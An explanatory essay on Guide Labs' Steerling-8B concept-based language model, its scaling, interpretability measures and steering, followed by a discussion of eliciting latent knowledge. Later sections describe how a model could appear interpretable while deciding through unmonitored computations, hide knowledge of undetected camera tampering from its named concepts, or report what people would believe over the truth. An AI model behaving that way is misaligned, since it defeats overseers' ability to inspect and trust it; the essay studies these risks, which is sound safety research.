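The main run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. During it, Guide Labs raised the average share of masked tokens from about 20% to 80%. This schedule had looked slightly better than a constant one in small experiments. In the full run, however, scores on some knowledge and reasoning tests began to fall around the midpoint, and the named and unnamed parts became more correlated towards the end. Guide Labs attributes this to the heavy masking and the reduced use of true labels, though it inferred both causes from the timing.

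Mid-training, a second stage with 150 billion tokens, was meant to repair these problems. Guide Labs made several changes:

- It added much more mathematics and code, and returned to masking rates spread evenly between low and high.
- It reduced $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0, so that the model ended its training with only its own concept predictions.
- It randomly switched off 30% of the residual instead of 10%, and also penalised covariance between the residual and the named part.
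- It limited each token to its 32 most active named concepts and 128 most active unnamed ones, which makes explanations shorter.

The model also had to learn to respond when someone changes a concept. After the main run, adding a concept's vector to the internal state often had little effect or made the text worse, which Guide Labs puts down to the model never having seen such changes in training. Mid-training therefore included four short phases on about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens. In these phases, Guide Labs added the vector for a concept at masked positions that express it and trained the model with two extra losses. One requires the concept's own activation to rise. The other is

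$$-\log\sum_{y\in T_c}p(y),$$

averaged over those positions, where $T_c$ is a set of words with high lift for the concept. If these words have a total probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and it falls to 0.69 if their probability rises to 0.5.

Interchange intervention training needs a kind of program that nobody has for ordinary text. Guide Labs instead requires only that a concept's typical words become more likely. If the concept is football, a model can meet this requirement by using more football vocabulary, even if the concept plays no part in how the model determines who won a match.

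## What do the named concepts do in the large model, and what do they cost?

In an example from Guide Labs' technical report, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. A version of Steerling-8B tuned to follow instructions warns of the risk and recommends diversifying. The named concepts that contribute most to a passage of this answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These names fit the topic, but they would probably fit as well if the model had recommended buying the stock. To evaluate the concepts, we also need to know how much the output depends on them, whether people can use them to control the model, and how much they reduce the model's capability.

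### Does the cost grow with scale?

Guide Labs' researchers trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models that fill in masked tokens, and a version of each with the concept module. For each family they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each budget, giving smaller models more text. They then estimated the size with the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a power law to these losses. They also fitted the losses of all the models to

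$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Estimate of $L_\infty$ (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.61–1.36) |
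| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (1.00–2.10) |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept module shifts the exponents of the power laws by a small, fixed amount and that its performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. In the range tested, the models with concepts improved slightly faster than the ordinary ones. If that continued, they would eventually overtake the ordinary models, but Guide Labs doesn't claim they will. The company thinks the small models with concepts start at a disadvantage because the concept library is the same size for every model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which makes their improvement look steeper than it will be at larger scales.

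The estimates of $L_\infty$ probably have the same problem. The estimated limit is about 0.7 nats lower with a concept module, which shouldn't happen because the module can't make text more predictable. The exponent for the best model size is also uncertain. The module raised it from 0.53 to 0.62 for next-token models but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50 for diffusion models, and three of the four intervals are roughly 0.15 wide. For the diffusion models with concepts, an appendix gives this exponent as 0.503 in a table and 0.686 in the text.

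The largest compute budget in the four families is about 50 times the smallest, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these models. The fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction is fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but the difference means that Steerling-8B typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than predicted. We can't tell from this how much the concepts raise the loss at this size, because Guide Labs reports no 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without them.

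The cost is also low partly because Guide Labs kept the residual, without which a smaller model performed clearly worse.

The compute figures leave out the labelling, which probably took only about 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B. This estimate assumes the usual two operations per parameter per token, for an annotator with about 600 million parameters that processed 1.5 trillion tokens once.

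### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in percent. The third column excludes the two mathematics tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All seven tests | Five tests without mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
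| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 63.7 |

The report describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right for the mean of the six, 57.8, but OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of mathematics, which Guide Labs added in large amounts during mid-training. It scored 44.4% on GSM8K, which tests school-level word problems, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2. On the other five tests, it averages about two points less than either.

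LLaDA is probably the most similar of the six, because it is also a diffusion model. It has no concepts, but it also differs from Steerling-8B in training text and compute, so even this comparison can't isolate any performance lost because of the concepts. Most of the scores come from the other models' own reports, which may have used different test conditions, and all six models are old by late 2026.

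### Four measures of interpretability

Guide Labs' researchers use four measures to test whether the concept module works as intended:

- **Concept loss** measures how far the model's activations for the named concepts are from the annotator's labels on new text. Lower is better.
- **Concept independence loss** measures the covariance between the named part of the internal state, $\hat k$, and the unnamed part, $\hat u$. Lower is better.
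- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's logit that comes from the two concept parts and not from the residual. Higher is better, up to 1.
- **Known concept alignment** measures whether a named concept promotes suitable words. The researchers take the tokens that the concept's vector raises most, and the language model Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the name.

For each measure $m$ they fitted a curve that levels off as compute $C$ grows:

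$$m(C)=e\pm A\,C^{-\beta}.$$

Here $e$ is the value that the measure approaches. All four measures improved with compute in both families with concepts. The curves explained 50% to 73% of the variation among the models. The table compares the curves' predictions for Steerling-8B with the results.

| Measure | Variation explained (diffusion models) | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 65% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
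| Independence loss | 73% | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 52% | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 64% | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These predictions are reasonable, but the curves give little evidence of where the improvement will stop. For alignment in the diffusion models, the interval for $e$ runs from about 3.8 to 5, so the concepts' words might become almost perfect with enough compute or stay about as good as they are in Steerling-8B.

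Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models learn the named concepts more reliably and separate them more cleanly, while more training data improves the concepts' alignment with human meanings. In Steerling-8B's main run, though, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73. The training schedules changed during the run, so the decline doesn't refute the general trend.

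The concept loss looks impressively small, but most concepts are absent from most passages, so even a poor model would score well. A rough calculation shows how well. The annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each test passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p=0.000245$, would have an average loss of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\approx0.0023.$$

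Steerling-8B's 0.002 is rounded, so it doesn't show how much better the model does. Precision and recall for each concept would be more informative, but Guide Labs doesn't report them for the language model.

The independence loss is the main basis for the claim that larger models are "more disentangled". It compares the whole named part with the whole unnamed part, so it can't detect whether the variable for one named concept also carries information about another. It can't detect nonlinear dependence either. The score also depends on the length of the vectors, so halving every unnamed vector would reduce the score to a quarter without changing the correlation between the two parts.

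Alignment is the most direct test of whether the concepts' names fit. The main training run doesn't specifically train a concept's vector to promote suitable words, so a score of 3.77 suggests that most named vectors have a recognisable connection to their names. But the measure uses only the vectors, not the activations, so a concept whose vector promotes ideal words could still become active in the wrong passages.

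### How much of the output comes from named concepts?

Guide Labs' headline figure is the concept contribution. Guide Labs gave it as "over 84%" when it released the model, and its later technical report gives 0.876. The formula for a token $y$ is

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_y|+|\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y|+|\hat u^\top W_y|+|\varepsilon^\top W_y|},$$

so it adds named and unnamed concepts together. Neither the technical report, including its appendices, nor the company's posts on the model's release and its unnamed concepts give a figure for the named concepts alone. A model whose unnamed part simply copied the internal state would score close to 1 without a single useful named concept.

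Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts accounted for 7–18% of the total at each token, and unnamed concepts for most of the rest. The test covered one short sentence, and Morishige seems to have measured shares of the internal state rather than of the logits. If the result is typical, most of the 0.876 comes from variables without names. Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's logit into named, unnamed and residual parts, which would make this easy to check.

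Even a correct split wouldn't fully show which part determines the model's choice of words. Suppose the model is choosing between "goalkeeper" and "striker". The concepts add 7 to the logit of each word, while the residual adds 1 to "goalkeeper" and nothing to "striker". The concept contribution for "goalkeeper" is 7/8, or 0.875, but only the residual makes it more likely than "striker". A named concept can also decide between two words even when its contribution is small. A better measure would compare the logits of competing words.

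People can interpret some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks at the words each one promotes most. One concept responds to British spelling, another to words for "you" in six languages, and another to typing errors. Concept coherence scores, calculated from the model's own vectors, mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30 for unnamed concepts and between 0.35 and 0.45 for named ones, but a language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

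So the unnamed part contains some recognisable ideas. But someone has to find and name them after training, as with a sparse autoencoder, and the labels don't guarantee that another training run would produce the same ideas.

### What went wrong, and what later training repaired

The independence loss stayed near zero for about two thirds of the main run. It then rose sharply as the named and unnamed parts became more correlated, peaking at about 2.7 and ending at 1.91. Mid-training lowered the loss by 19%, to 1.55, which is still far above its level during most of the main run.

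MMLU scores also fell by about a quarter from their peak. Guide Labs suspected that heavy masking was the cause. To test this, it continued training the finished model on 10 billion tokens, once with evenly spread masking rates and once with heavy masking. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with the even rates and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking, so heavy masking was very probably the main cause.

After the full mid-training, MMLU reached 46.4%, and GSM8K rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. These repairs show that the concepts didn't make the decline on MMLU unavoidable. They also show that small experiments can miss problems, since the masking schedule had looked harmless in them.

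### Does steering work better than asking?

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the internal state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onward:

$$h\leftarrow h+\gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}.$$

The strength $\gamma$ varies between concepts so that the largest direct effect on any word's logit is the same for every concept. Guide Labs' researchers tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The researchers combined the two average scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

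| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, after the main run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering produced text that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they were injected.

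After mid-training, in which the model practised with injected vectors, the combined score rose to 1.148, still slightly below the old result for prompting. Prompting might have improved too, but Guide Labs doesn't report a new result for it, or say how many concepts still fail to respond.

The steering phases mainly made the steered text more readable. In a separate comparison with the same 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy training, adding these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244. Benchmark scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement in expressing concepts therefore came from the rest of mid-training.

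Removing a concept is harder than adding one. Each vector raises some words and lowers others, so subtracting it makes the lowered words more likely. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. It therefore also changes each word's logit directly:

$$\ell_v\leftarrow\ell_v-s\max\!\left(0,\ W_v^\top\frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}\right).$$

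Here $s$ is the strength of the suppression. The formula penalises words associated with the concept and doesn't reward the others. This may keep terms about publishing out of a text, but their absence doesn't show that the model has stopped using the concept.

Other tests are less complete. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) steered the model towards 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The paper did not compare steering with prompting. Morishige added the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" to a prompt about renting a flat, and the text moved from general advice to evictions. When the concept was added at a strength of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repeated tokens.

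Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the method to harmful requests. It suppresses selected concepts and copies in the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that led to harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Copying the activations of a refusal can produce a refusal without showing which concepts caused the harmful answer. The post doesn't report how often the method blocks harmless requests, and Guide Labs says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

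Nearly all of these results come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them because the instruction-tuned model powers its product Clarity. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the product in June. Morishige's trial is a useful but small outside check, and Morishige had found no independent benchmarks as of March 2026. Guide Labs' posts from June to October cover the product, cell editing, scaling laws and running text-diffusion models, and none of their titles announces a larger successor to Steerling-8B.

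### Does the real computation happen earlier?

Soon after the release, a LessWrong post about Guide Labs' announcement objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the readings of a tool meant to inspect it. The model could learn to produce good readings while making its decisions through computations the tool doesn't measure.

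The output layer in Guide Labs' model is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how removing a concept changes each logit while everything else stays fixed. This partly answers what the concepts do, because it shows that they have a causal effect on the output. A successful probe wouldn't guarantee such an effect.

But this calculation would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random, because its exactness comes from the linearity of the final sum. It doesn't show that the concepts match their names. Guide Labs acknowledges this with the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's effect on the output can be calculated exactly, but its name describes only part of the information it carries. The company doesn't report a test for such leakage in Steerling-8B.

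Linearity also doesn't explain what happens in the 32 layers below the concept module. Those layers may already have computed the answer by the time a state reaches the module. The module then divides the result into concepts, whose names may describe the word the model is about to produce more than the reasons for it. In Morishige's example, the strongest named concept at "popular" promoted the words "popular" and "famous". In the savings example, the model could have settled on recommending diversification entirely in the earlier layers. This concern has experimental support, since assigning variables to layers close to the output didn't work in Geiger and colleagues' digit task.

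Steering provides some evidence about the earlier layers, because the text changes when Guide Labs adds the vectors there. This shows that the layers respond to the vectors, but not that they use the same concepts when nobody adds anything. People can also steer ordinary language models this way. A stronger test would take two questions with different answers, swap one named concept's activation between them, and check whether the answers change as the concept's meaning predicts. Guide Labs reports no such test. It limits its claim to particular questions about attribution and doesn't claim to explain every part of the network.

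The objection about "forbidden" training is less convincing for the current model. The concept loss rewards agreement with a text's labels, whatever the text is about, so it doesn't encourage the model to hide a concept such as deception. This could change with one of the future uses that Guide Labs proposes, in which training would reward a model for the concepts it uses to decide. A model could then earn the reward by activating the approved named concepts while its unnamed concepts, residual or earlier layers still carried the information that determines the answer.

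## Would a matched variable reveal what the model knows when people cannot check?

A concept label records whether a person, or a model standing in for a person, judged the concept present in an example. A variable that matches every label might track either the concept itself or what people would say about it. These differ only where people would be wrong, which is also where inspecting the model's variables would be most useful.

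### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks, traps and other devices. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current camera footage to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

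Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks fine, so people approve the plan. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor had to work out what would happen to the camera, so its internal state must reflect the theft somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report facts like this one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

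Christiano and colleagues imagine attaching a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A **direct translator** finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor's state and puts it into human terms.
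- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

A named concept variable, such as one for "the diamond is present", is a small reporter of this kind.

### Two variables that fit every label

| Case | Is the diamond present? | Would a person say it is present? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
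| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph of it in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera and leaves no trace | No | Yes | None |

A variable for the second column and a variable for the third both match every label, and a million more examples like the first three rows wouldn't distinguish them. Asking someone to label the last row from the footage would make things worse, because they would write "yes", which would count as an error for the variable that tracks the diamond.

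Even a few such mistakes can matter. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training a truthful reporter takes 10,000 examples, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. The machine-written labels behind Steerling-8B surely contain errors much more often. A variable that predicts what the labelling model would write, mistakes included, fits such labels better than one that tracks the truth. Christiano and colleagues still consider label errors the more manageable part of the problem. Developers could, for example, recheck the few examples with unusually large influence on the trained reporter.

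Making the output depend on the variable, as a bottleneck does, also doesn't determine whether the variable represents what is true or what people believe. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people believe is often more useful for that than what is true.

This resembles the impossibility theorem, in which two cameras turn different variables into the same pictures. In both cases, more than one solution fits the training data, more data of the same kind doesn't help, and the learner's inductive bias determines which solution it finds. But Locatello and colleagues proved their result and showed how to construct the rival variables, whereas Christiano and colleagues describe plausible situations in which particular training methods would fail. The pictures also give no reason to call one camera's variables right and the other's wrong. The two diamond variables,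 however, disagree about a fact, so one correct label for an undetectable theft would distinguish them if people could obtain it.

### Better labels and extra penalties

People can get some of these labels by having someone operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator knows about the hacked camera, so a variable that simulates an ordinary viewer won't match the label. But a variable for "what a person would conclude after checking for every trick that people know" will still match. It fails only when the AI uses a trick that nobody could have thought of, such as one based on physics people don't understand. AI assistants could teach people more such tricks. But training a network to predict may uncover useful facts with less computation than any assistant needs to explain them, so people probably still couldn't label some cases.

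Another option is to penalise the unwanted variable for the complexity of its computation. Simulating a person requires a whole model of human reasoning, while looking up the diamond might be simple, so the penalty should favour the truth. Christiano and colleagues object that the look-up gets longer as the predictor describes the world in finer detail, while the model of human reasoning stays the same. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that are either alive or dead. A person in that world may know an object only as something that moves diagonally, but the look-up has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, which can be very large.

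Restricting the variable to the early stages of the predictor's computation could also help. If the predictor works out events in order, it represents the theft before it computes the final footage, so the variable can't be computed from the footage. But if a thief rigs the camera before stealing the diamond, what people will believe is settled before the theft happens. Christiano and colleagues found an objection to every penalty they tried, although some of the objections depend on assumptions that may not hold.

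### When the model has no variable for "diamond"

A person might keep track of the diamond with a single variable with the values "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". A predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. To translate, a reporter has to search all the points for a diamond. This is a mild case of ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a model that predicts social change from patterns so abstract that they never refer to individual people. They worry most about messier cases, in which a model's terms are useful but have no short explanation in human language.

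Sometimes the human concept itself is mistaken. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. They would label the party "miasma", and a variable that tracks infection could match such labels well. People would probably give the same label if a poisoner had made the guests ill. Christiano and colleagues would want the model to distinguish the two cases, but they set such flawed concepts aside and focus on questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

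Supervised disentanglement seems to avoid the mismatch by requiring the model to use human concepts from the start. The ARC report discusses a related idea called imitative generalization, which searches for the changes to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. Ideally, "diamond" and "robber" would keep their meanings throughout, but the picture that predicts best may omit these concepts, or keep the words and change what they mean. Christiano and colleagues consider the second outcome just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. Labels don't fully prevent this change in meaning, because they fix a variable's meaning only for the kinds of cases that people have labelled.

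Another obstacle is that the method has to be practical. Christiano and colleagues want one that takes little extra computation and leaves the model's predictions about as good as before, since otherwise developers have a reason to build the unrestricted model instead. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B for performance reasons, so the design that seems practical still lets the model use terms nobody has named. A stricter design could work in practice if it reduced accuracy only slightly and developers agreed to accept that.

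### Where the knowledge can go instead

Suppose a model built like Steerling-8B controls the vault. It has a named concept, "diamond present", and an unnamed concept, number 812, which happens to become active when someone has tampered with a camera and left no trace. After such a theft, "diamond present" has an activation of 0.98 and concept 812 has an activation of 0.9. The model uses concept 812 to predict what the camera will show next, for example if the thief's screen is about to lose power. All the training losses allow this:

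- The concept loss is low because "diamond present" agrees with every label.
- The reconstruction loss even favours concept 812, because no named concept covers undetectable tampering.
- The independence loss is low because rare events cause very little covariance. If a diamond appears in half of all examples and 1 example in 1,000 involves such tampering, the covariance between the two concepts is only about 0.0005.

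Removing the unnamed concepts wouldn't be enough, because the residual could carry the same information. A leaky named variable could also carry it, for example by taking the value 0.98 for a real diamond and 0.97 for a picture of one.

Nothing in this example rewards the model for hiding the theft. The labels just don't cover it. Someone could in principle discover what concept 812 stands for by looking at the examples that activate it. But Steerling-8B has over 100,000 unnamed concepts, so they would first need a reason to look at this one. The examples would also seem to show only an ordinary diamond on a pedestal.

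### A method can fail the worst case and still help

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it would clearly fail, even if that situation is unlikely. In each round, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. They set this standard because a method that works for today's models may stop working soon after models surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could meet it.

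Training on concept labels fails this standard because of the case in the last row of the table. But the standard is meant for theoretical research, and the ARC report gives different advice to someone who has to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. It recommends training many reporters, with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that goes wrong will most likely give the answer a person would give, so one alarming answer deserves more weight than several reassuring ones.

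Named variables suit this approach because it is easy to add more of them to a model. If each of ten "diamond present" variables independently had a 30% chance of tracking the diamond itself, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Variables trained on similar labels probably share the same faults, so the real chance would be lower. Christiano and colleagues also warn that the argument fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with each other.

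### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The fourth row would matter less if models tended to form human concepts anyway. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of minds end up with roughly the same concepts because the world favours those concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to some evidence for this convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks also contain many representations that people can interpret, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks successfully.

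Their theorems ask when a person's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of a model's, whatever variables the model uses. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, such as measurements of two distant parts of a gas, and let $\Lambda$ be the person's latent variable. The guarantee has three conditions:

1. **Agreement:** the person and the model give the same probabilities to the observations.
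2. **Mediation:** the observations are independent once the latent variable is known, so that $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$. The model's latent variable must also satisfy this.
3. **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines the person's latent variable, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

A latent variable that satisfies the second and third conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can determine it from any part of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help us predict the details of another.

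The observations are independent given the model's latent variable, so that variable must contain anything they have in common. The temperature can be determined from either observation, so the model's variable must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary. A model could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable, since both satisfy mediation, so a variable that can be translated from any such model must be computable from each observation alone.

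This is a strong result because it needs no labels and assumes little about how the model works. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that each observation determines on its own. In most real cases this condition holds only approximately, which the theorems allow for.

The theorems also don't separate concepts from each other. If two photographs show the same ball with independent noise in each, colour and size together form a natural latent, but colour alone doesn't, because the photographs also have size in common. A code that stores colour + size and colour − size satisfies the conditions just as well. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it and work out which part is colour.

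Approximation is a more serious problem for the diamond. Suppose two cameras always agree, they show a diamond half the time, and 1 in 1,000 of those diamonds is an illusion. Either camera leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence is very nearly a natural latent. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model's latent variable leaves little uncertainty about the diamond on average. But a variable for "the cameras show a diamond" also leaves only about 0.006 bits, and it is wrong about every undetected theft.

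### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments can partly answer whether a variable trained on easy cases also works on hard ones. The most common way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes, but this doesn't help if the answers are unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests an alternative on 12 datasets, using language models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when it doesn't. This setup deliberately recreates the table, with cases where the truth and an untrustworthy answer agree and cases where they don't.

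The experiment trained probes on the models' internal states in the truthful setting and tested them in the "Bob" setting. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between the models' truthful and erroneous answers. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, it recovered 75%. So the probes mostly learned to track the right answer rather than what the model was about to say, even though training didn't require this.

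This is encouraging evidence that simple probes can favour the truth, but the conditions made that easier. The researchers had added the errors to models that could already answer correctly, and many of the questions covered familiar topics such as arithmetic, for which people and models are likely to have similar concepts. The wrong answers came from an artificial rule rather than from a model's representation of what people believe. Even the hard questions had known answers, because the researchers needed them to score the probes. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

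A guarantee that a method extends human concepts safely to new cases would be much stronger than good average performance. In the LessWrong discussion *implications of automated ontology identification*, one side argues that a method with this guarantee could be applied repeatedly to its own results, and would eventually have to settle questions that depend on human values, even though its training data contained only answers to objective questions. The other side asks why a reporter couldn't answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones without being able to continue indefinitely. Such a reporter might be enough for the vault, if the hard questions it could answer included the thefts that matter.

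### Giving the model's concepts a name

Most of these methods try to get a model to use human concepts or translate into them. We could also extend human language with words for the model's concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) took a first step by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Each word is a new vector of numbers. They trained only these vectors, using questions that ended with a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by answers with a certain property.

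Hewitt and colleagues tested seven properties on the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model could also describe the words, although it had never seen a definition of them. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

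Some descriptions worked on the model but would mislead a person. Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass their test without telling people what the word means.

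People didn't learn any new concepts in these experiments, because the researchers chose the seven properties and all of them already had ordinary names. A further experiment came closer to a machine concept, with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The method also needs examples of what the new word should mean. For undetectable tampering, nobody could find such examples by watching the footage, but someone could collect the cases that activate an unnamed concept, such as number 812, train a word on them, and ask the model to define it.
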